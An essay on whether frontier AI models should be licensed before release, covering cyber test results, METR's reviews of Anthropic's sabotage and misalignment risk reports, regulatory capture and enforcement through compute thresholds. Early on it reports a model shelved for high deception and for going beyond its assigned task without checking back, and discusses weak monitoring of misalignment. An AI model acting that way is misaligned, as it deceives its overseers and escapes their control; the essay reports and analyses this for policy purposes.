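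EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Twelve failures would prove much less, since a model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing 12 times in a row.

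Those conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But they do mean that OpenAI could not get a licence for either model by arguing that the model can't hack a well-defended network, and would have to show that the safeguards work.

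Tests of this kind quickly become too easy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April, and that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for "a lot longer". Once a model solves the hardest tasks available, testers can no longer determine the limits of its abilities.

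In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks by itself, based partly on trends from earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic. Relying on trends weakens an inability argument, because a sudden jump in ability is one of the things a licence is supposed to catch.

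Tests can also reveal bad behaviour. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

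Supporters of licensing can draw some encouragement from this case. OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its model failed to meet a standard. The standard did not stop the company from releasing models altogether, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. However, OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to publishing a safety case about a model's aims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

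METR reviewed that conclusion in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

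Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

METR's reviews of the risks from AI automating research followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

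Whether the October review would support granting a licence depends on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would support approval if developers had to show that their models were probably safe, but the review would be a reason to refuse if they had to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence. Because the reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, a more capable model might not get the same verdict even if its aims were just as good.

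### What if nobody can meet the standard?

Many supporters of licensing would accept the refusal of a license. They think that if one of the best-funded AI companies, writing at length about its own models, can't argue convincingly that the models' aims are safe, the models should not be released until somebody can. Russell made this point when he told the Senate that developers should not be exempted just because the rules were hard to meet. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not sell its next model without solving that problem would have a strong reason to pay for the research.

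Voluntary promises to wait may not last. In the exchange that Mowshowitz describes, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for revising its safety policy to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company under competitive pressure may have good reasons to want it, but supporters can fairly argue that this is why the requirement belongs in law.

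Opponents reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A legislature that wants to stop the release of new frontier models can openly debate a ban and vote on it. If it passes a licensing law instead, it may impose a ban that few members knew they were voting for. Companies would then spend months on applications that could not succeed. A safe model would have no better chance than an unsafe one because, as in the earlier arithmetic, a test too weak to change the regulator's decision leaves the default in place.

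Opponents are right that refusing every model does not separate safe models from unsafe ones. A ban could still be the better choice if a mistake would be terrible enough, but its supporters have to justify its drawbacks and say what evidence would end it. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval took most of a century to develop, as better trials and statistics made stricter rules possible. They also recognise that an AI catastrophe could happen before AI regulation has had time to develop in the same way.

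A licensing law could require different evidence for different safety claims. Developers can run trials to test whether a model helps beginners with a particular weapon, and the law could require a safe result with a margin for later improvements. Tests have already found hacking ability in models, so developers would have to show that their safeguards hold up against determined attackers, or release the model only to customers they have vetted.

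No comparable test exists for a model's aims. A regulator could accept a judgment like METR's, that the risk is probably low, for a model with limited abilities that its developer can monitor and switch off. The same judgment should count for less with a model that can break into well-defended networks, because its developer can no longer rely on it being too weak to do much harm if its aims are bad.

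## Does licensing protect the companies already ahead?

Testing a model thoroughly and writing a safety case take staff, computing and time, and the companies ahead in AI have the most of these. Critics argue that a licence therefore costs a large company less relative to its size, which holds back smaller rivals even if nobody intended it. They make a separate claim that large companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. The first claim could be true even under an honest and competent agency, so lawmakers would have to address it when they design the licence. Whether the second is true depends on which rules the companies have tried to get.

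### What a licence costs a newcomer

Suppose it costs $20 million to get a licence. That is 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget and 40 per cent of a $50 million one. A large company can also spread the cost over more models. If setting up a testing team costs $15 million and testing each model costs $5 million, a company that releases ten models pays $6.5 million for each, while a newcomer with one model pays $20 million.

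Delay can cost a newcomer even more. A company that spends $50 million a year and has nothing to sell until its model is approved needs another $25 million to survive a six-month review. An established company can keep selling its older models in the meantime.

But the established company also has to pay, so it gains only if weaker competition is worth more to it than the licence costs. Refusal is a bigger risk to it than that cost. If a release is worth $5 billion and the agency has a 5 per cent chance of blocking it, the company would lose $250 million on average, more than twelve times what it spends on complying. A company that wanted protection would therefore prefer a licence that is expensive but almost certain to be granted to anyone with a big safety department. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which asked for safety programmes, was closer to that than Marcus's safety case, which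 the reviewers could reject.

The importance of compliance costs also depends on whom the law covers. A company that can spend $1 billion on training can afford $20 million for tests, so these costs are a weak objection to licensing the largest training runs. The objection is much stronger if every high-risk use of AI needs a licence, because many small companies sell products such as facial recognition.

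### Why an industry might want regulation

The second claim goes back to 1971, when Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can help an industry by giving it money, keeping out new rivals, weakening substitutes for its products or fixing prices. Stigler thought established companies would often rather have the government keep out rivals than give them money, because new companies would join the industry to claim a share of the money.

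American oil refiners were one of Stigler's examples. Quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, and a subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the subsidy with newcomers. Stigler also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since Congress created the board in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight grew and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

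Officials could refuse these licences to a new airline or trucking company because they thought the existing ones were enough, but none of the main AI proposals of 2023 would have let a regulator refuse a safe model for that reason. An AI agency could still gradually come to protect existing developers, but it would have to present its refusals as safety decisions.

Stigler's own evidence also complicates the idea that regulation always favours the biggest companies. The smallest refiners got import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, against 3.8 per cent for the largest, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which people now associate with him. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket praises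 the article but lists overclaiming first among its five main weaknesses.

Groups outside the industry may try to use the rules too. Stigler found that American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed more with railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the trains. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry about a central AI regulator. AI may threaten the jobs or profits of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, and any of them might press the regulator for restrictions that have little to do with safety.

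Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how some people can support a rule out of sincere concern while others support it out of self-interest. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, when he was surprised to find that some companies feared losing the costly rules that applied to them.

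In the AI debate, critics usually cast researchers such as Bengio as the Baptists and companies such as OpenAI as the bootleggers. That would explain how licensing gained support in 2023, but it doesn't show whether licensing is a good idea, just as who lobbied for Sunday closing doesn't show whether it reduced drunkenness.

### The critics of 2023

Within days of Altman's Senate testimony, Alex Ratner, a computer scientist who ran the AI company Snorkel, called his proposal self-serving and "designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". Ratner accepted that AI's risks were serious, but thought early regulation would lock in the lead of a few companies and destroy the open research that had made their products possible. Not all heads of smaller companies agreed. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) also quotes Florian Douetteau, chief executive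 of the software company Dataiku, who supported licensing as long as it kept pace with the technology.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave a fuller account of the danger in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this concentration would worsen five risks:

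- A security flaw in one model would affect the thousands of apps that use it.
- Someone looking for work could be rejected everywhere if all employers screened applicants with the same model.
- A few developers would decide what people may say in conversations with AI.
- The opinions their chatbots express could influence the views of millions.
- The companies would gain more power over policy, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

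All five risks already exist to some degree, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without a licence. How much a licence would worsen them depends on how much further it would reduce the number of companies. Keeping out one of six developers would leave people with slightly less choice, but stopping everyone from publishing model parameters would be a much greater loss, because thousands of companies and researchers adapt open-weight models for their own purposes.

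Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments could not enforce a licence. This is in tension with their concern about concentration, because a licence that anyone can ignore would not protect the leading companies from competition. Both arguments can hold only if law-abiding newcomers obey the rule while malicious developers evade it. That is plausible, and licensing would then reduce competition without stopping malicious developers.

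Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023 with an essay called *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He worried about who could still use a model that the public could not. A developer refused a release licence still has the model, and a government may have it too, while everyone else has to use something weaker. This objection is harder to answer than the one about compliance costs because it applies even if the licence is free. Supporters can partly answer it by licensing internal use as well, as *Certified Safe* proposes, but a licensed company would still have abilities that others lacked.

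Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction to get laws that would damage open-source AI, which they would rather not compete with. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

Open-source developers had the most to lose. People who give a model away have no sales from which to recover $20 million. They also can't meet some of the conditions a licence might set, such as monitoring users or keeping a way to shut the model down. It is fairly easy to protect them from the cost of a licence, for example by waiving the fee, but that wouldn't help them meet these conditions. Exempting them from the safety conditions would exempt some of the riskiest releases, because nobody can reverse an open release.

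### How good are the replies?

Supporters usually answer the cost objection with a threshold, such as the compute threshold in *Certified Safe*. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a law exempted everyone who spent less than $100 million on training, the $20 million licence would cost a covered developer at most 20 per cent of its training budget.

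A threshold deals with most of the problem for start-ups far below it. It works less well for companies about to cross it, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. They have a reason to train slightly smaller models to avoid the cost. A government could phase in the requirements so that the cost rises more gradually. It could also pay for some of the tests, although a subsidy would make it cheaper to submit an unsafe model too.

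The Blumenthal-Hawley framework tried to address capture with strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Such rules can stop an official from owning shares in a company or going straight to work for one, but they do little about an honest official who depends on the companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies for help, even though those companies have their own interests. It says the danger is greatest in industries that change quickly, know more than their regulators and have concentrated resources, all of which describe frontier AI.

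Another reply is that a company's motive doesn't refute its argument. This is true, and it applies to the critics too. When LeCun attacked licensing, he worked for Meta, which published the parameters of its models and stood to gain if the idea failed. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. People can assess whether a licence would reduce the danger from stolen models without trusting Altman, but they should be suspicious when a company says that only a few developers could ever meet a particular standard. Hinton and Bengio support licensing and don't run AI companies that would profit from it, so that reason for suspicion doesn't apply to them, though they could still be wrong about the economics.

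### What happened with medicines and medical devices

Drug and device regulation offers better evidence on the first claim than the AI debate does. According to Conversable Economist (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, observed that large established companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. He also blamed the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms for the exit of many smaller banks.

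Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows that a regulator can approve large companies' products faster even if those companies haven't captured it. The agency in his model wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe and has no bias towards any company. It knows more about a company that has applied many times, so it needs less new information to reach a decision, even if the company's safety reputation is below average. A large company also tends to reach a new market earlier, when patients with no other treatment are pressing for an approval, and it can better afford to wait.

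Small companies may also suffer more from the agency's mistakes. Carpenter and Ting find that when companies test only briefly, wrong refusals fall mainly on small companies, while wrong approvals are more likely for large ones, which can test more cheaply. The pattern reverses when companies test for a long time. If frontier developers have only a few months for tests, the result for brief testing seems more relevant, with wrong refusals hurting newcomers and wrong approvals reducing safety.

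But being first is sometimes a disadvantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined high-risk medical devices, using 30 years of data according to the Smith School of Business. It found that the first device of its kind spent 34 per cent longer in review than those that followed, or an extra 7.2 months. Fierce Biotech reports Stern's estimate that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million it took to bring such a device to market.

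In medicines, the advantage goes to early entrants instead. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) argues that the first drugs for a disease may get more favourable treatment than later ones, even if the later ones are better, either because companies have captured the agency or because the agency is responding to patients. In an online discussion of her early results at IGERT (2013), Stern said the approval system therefore shortens the time a pioneering device has the market to itself but lengthens it for a pioneering drug.

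An AI licence could resemble either. The leading company would usually be the first to apply with a model that had a new dangerous ability, and it might have to wait while the agency developed a test for it. A follower could then use the finished test. In that case, licensing would slow the leaders more than the companies just behind them. Stern found that long reviews had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that reviews shortened meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. An AI agency that published its requirements early would therefore help everyone, particularly companies without the money to get through a long wait.

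Even so, the delay for pioneers seems to have hurt small companies. Privately held companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the pioneering ones. Stern considers this consistent with going first being relatively more expensive for companies short of money. Small companies might have made fewer pioneering devices for other reasons, such as the cost of research.

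*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides stronger evidence on cause and effect because it examines what happened when the rules changed. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Companies must usually support a Class III device with clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, they show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Class I generally requires only registration. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, and companies find it hard to predict when this will happen.

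Rogers compared these devices with three other groups: similar devices whose class didn't change, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the differences that followed. The table gives the main results.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
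|---|---|---|
| Change in requirements | From clinical evidence to a lighter review | From a lighter review to registration |
| New patents | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Entry by new companies | Up 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Down |

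The 600 per cent increase started from a low base. Before the change, about one new company entered the market for a given type of device every ten years, and afterwards about seven did. Only 12 types of device in the study moved from Class III to Class II. Established companies also expanded into these markets. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, noted that new entrants supplied only about 30 per cent of the additional devices in an earlier version of the study.

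The newcomers were mostly real competitors. Of the 20 new makers of spinal implants that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary of a large company. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their device applications by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced. The smallest companies also increased their patents the most. Company size did not correlate with FDA experience in his data, so knowing how to deal with the agency seems to be an advantage separate from having money. This is good evidence that approval requirements hold back newcomers, even when nobody designed them to.

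The safety results are weaker evidence against licensing. Injuries fell when devices moved from Class II to Class I, and Rogers attributes much of the fall to lawsuits. Class II clearance had given companies some protection in court, and they took more care once they lost it. Consistent with this, he found no improvement in safety after a 2015 change to devices that had already lost the protection. The devices were also well understood. He estimates that moving a type of device out of Class III increases the share of serious accidents unless the type has been around for at least 30 years or so, and that the threshold for Class II is about 63 years. He calls review before sale "a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations", a description that fits frontier AI better than it fits ventilator tubing.

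Approval can help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American medical device rules with looser European ones and found signs that people learned something valuable from the stricter tests. In the later version of the paper, they estimate that without such tests buyers would be so wary that the market would shut down. They also estimate that American policy was close to the best level for the public, and that Europe could have gained 20 per cent more from the devices by requiring more tests. Buyers of AI can learn a good deal by trying a model themselves, but they can't easily tell whether it has a rare and dangerous fault. A hospital or bank that would otherwise choose a famous company might therefore buy from a new developer with a licence.

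### What the AI companies lobbied for

Altman neither kept asking for licensing nor opposed exemptions for small developers, though a leading company that wanted licensing mainly as protection would be expected to do both. At the 2023 hearing he warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not.

OpenAI was already less enthusiastic about regulation in its lobbying than its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in his testimony. In 2022 it had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, which would have brought strict legal duties. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that required approval would be "disastrous". Tech Brew reports that when Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, because "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of regulation that went too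 far. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes him as suggesting at the same hearing that the industry could work out the right standards by itself.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, points out that Altman's 2023 testimony mentioned safety dozens of times, but that references to it were absent in 2025. The technology doesn't easily explain the change, because Altman said in 2023 that the licence was for future models that approached human-level abilities, and those models were closer two years later.

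Altman repeated the new position in June 2026, after Trump's executive order set up voluntary testing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he asked for more money and scientists for the Commerce Department's testers, and urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for approval before release.

The companies' positions on state bills also fit poorly with the idea that they wanted to burden small rivals. California's SB 1047 targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have mainly burdened the leading companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Start-up investors also opposed the bill, arguing that it would hurt smaller companies that built on the large models.

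In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. A company can gain when a law requires what it already does, because its competitors then have to do the same. But SB 53's revenue threshold meant that those competitors were other large companies.

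The industry was also divided in its political donations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Much of the money has therefore been spent on the dispute over how strong the rules should be, and little on campaigning for licences.

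Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), reached a similar view from 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. They defined capture broadly, as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest, so it included weak rules as well as rules that keep out rivals. Most of the experts worried that the companies would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers created by regulation hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The other thought AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to have a market worth protecting, but that reason has since become much weaker.

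The experts interviewed also described how companies influence regulation. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, for example when a company announces its own safety policy and lawmakers then treat it as the starting point for legislation. Lobbying came up in 13 interviews and companies' control of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they know far more about them than Congress does. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. They also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

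Seventeen interviews can't establish what companies privately wanted, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' control over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law.

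Self-interest can still explain why Altman changed his mind. Stigler observed that an industry gains little from regulation if it can't control the substitutes, as when bus passengers can share cars instead. By 2025 Chinese companies were publishing strong open-weight models that an American licence could not have kept off the world market. Altman told the Senate that if rules held OpenAI back, people would use a better product from somebody else. His 2023 proposal may also have carried little risk because Congress was unlikely to act on it soon. But if self-interest can explain both asking for licences and campaigning against them, it is weak evidence that the original request was meant to keep out competitors.

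The lobbying record therefore gives little support to the claim that companies sought licensing as protection, and much more to the fear that they would weaken a licence once it existed. They have the advantage on technical details such as an agency's list of required tests. A captured agency might approve nearly everything from the large developers, which would give the public false assurance and still leave newcomers with the cost of applying.

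### A regulator that the industry pays for

The proposal most at risk of protecting the companies already ahead came from the industry in July 2026. Hassabis wanted AI companies to fund a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would make it a licence.

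The Trump administration was considering its own version, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month. 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal and that the technology and finance industries would both help set the safety standards. The watchdog would answer to the SEC.

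Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan, though they are usually rivals. Only a month earlier, Altman had urged Congress to reject required approval. Stigler would have found their praise easy to explain, since established companies were welcoming control over entry to their market through a body they would pay for. But they may also, or instead, have wanted clear rules, because the government had recently interfered with releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in ways the companies considered inconsistent.

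The Council on Foreign Relations compares an AI evaluator funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect its independence by having more public than industry governors, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, thinks such bodies can play a narrow role in overseeing AI, but only alongside public regulation.

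How the companies split the cost would matter too. Suppose the body needs $100 million a year and has ten members. If they pay equal shares, each owes $10 million, which is trivial for the leaders but a heavy burden for a newcomer. If they pay in proportion to revenue, a company with half the industry's sales pays $50 million and one with 0.5 per cent pays $500,000. That is fairer to the newcomer, but the body would then depend on one company for half its income. A compulsory levy collected by the government would reduce that company's leverage, because it could not threaten to stop paying.

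The Council on Foreign Relations recommends instead that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. This division is sensible because a large company could help itself most by influencing the standards, either making them too weak or requiring methods that only it can afford. The industry would still have some influence, since much of the expertise in testing frontier models is now inside the companies. Even a standards body with no industry money would probably have to hire people who used to work for the developers and might want to go back.

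## Can a licence requirement be enforced?

Even a regulator with no ties to the industry can license only the developers it can find. In June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology that the regulator would soon lose track of developers. A malicious developer would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to monitor the data centres where people train models. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more of them, which would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation.

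Their figures describe an earlier period. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of early 2023, took 60 days to train on 384 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Renting those chips at $1.44 an hour each, the lowest price they quoted, would cost about $800,000. They accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

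### How long a threshold lasts

Since 2023 the frontier has become more expensive, while each level of ability has become cheaper to reach. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes running models for customers. Developing a model costs far more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training of released models. A company that follows the leaders can skip many of the failed experiments.

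The computation needed for a given ability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher figure. Developers often keep their training computation secret, so each estimate depends on a small number of models. Companies also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

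Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, and that the training cost $500 million. The law requires a licence above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in *Certified Safe*. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, developers can train a model with this ability without a licence after t years, where

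rᵗ = 5, or t = ln 5 / ln r.

The cost reaches $1 million when rᵗ = 500. The table gives both times for four rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until training needs no licence | Time until training costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 1.5 years |

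Cheaper chips would slightly shorten the times in the last column. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of about 1.3 times a year for growth in hardware performance per dollar, which would cut 2.7 years to 2.4.

The government could keep lowering the threshold. If the computation needed for this ability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop to 5 × 10²⁴ operations after two years to keep covering it. A training run of that size would cost about $5 million, which many universities and ordinary companies could afford. This is the strongest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would increasingly catch models well behind the frontier, because the computation in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, while missing smaller models that had become dangerous.

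### Large training runs are hard to hide

Supporters can reply that the first model with a new ability still needs a huge data centre. The one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Nobody can secretly build one that size in a country with a working electricity regulator. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies that rent out computing power may be able to detect a large training run even if the developer doesn't report it.

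Supporters may also want only a few years of delay, during which software companies could repair the flaws that a new model can exploit and testers could learn what to look for in the next one. The value-of-waiting argument requires only enough delay for better information to arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a licence can't stop a malicious developer forever, but the developers who reach a new ability first are large companies that have offices and bank accounts, and a lot to lose from breaking the law.

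In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but describes several ways this concentration could stop helping enforcement. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. So once someone steals or publishes a dangerous model, officials would have to monitor very small groups of chips to stop people using it. Smugglers can also move chips to places with no records of them. And developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one training run across many smaller sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored sites, or by asking internet providers to look for traffic between them, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

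Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to be able to halt AI development if they decide they must. This requires much stricter control than a licence meant to buy time. Barnett thinks that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. A licence for individual models wouldn't restrict that research, so its thresholds would become less effective as training became more efficient.

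### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models shorten the delay that a licence requirement can impose, because people who want an ability don't have to train a model if they can download one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an average lag of about three months in October 2025. If an American regulator refused to license a model in January, people might be able to download one of similar general ability in May.

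Many of these models come from companies that the US would struggle to hold to a licence requirement. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Use on one marketplace is a poor measure of danger, since most office work doesn't need the smartest model and customers choose these models partly because they are cheap. The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and open models may be further behind on a particular skill such as attacking well-defended networks.

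Still, the lag is the best evidence against a licence that only one country adopts. The United States could forbid American companies to host or sell unlicensed foreign models, as it forbids the sale of unapproved foreign drugs. This would keep the models out of most hospitals and banks, but it would do little to stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy. The licence would still stop American developers from publishing a dangerous model, which matters most when they are ahead.

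### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also save much of the cost of training through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Ho reports that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation to train. At that rate, a $500 million model would cost $15 million to copy, but one early result may not apply directly to a frontier model.

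Distillation might help explain how Chinese companies stay so close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Skilled staff and published research could also explain how they stay close, and spending figures can't separate these causes.

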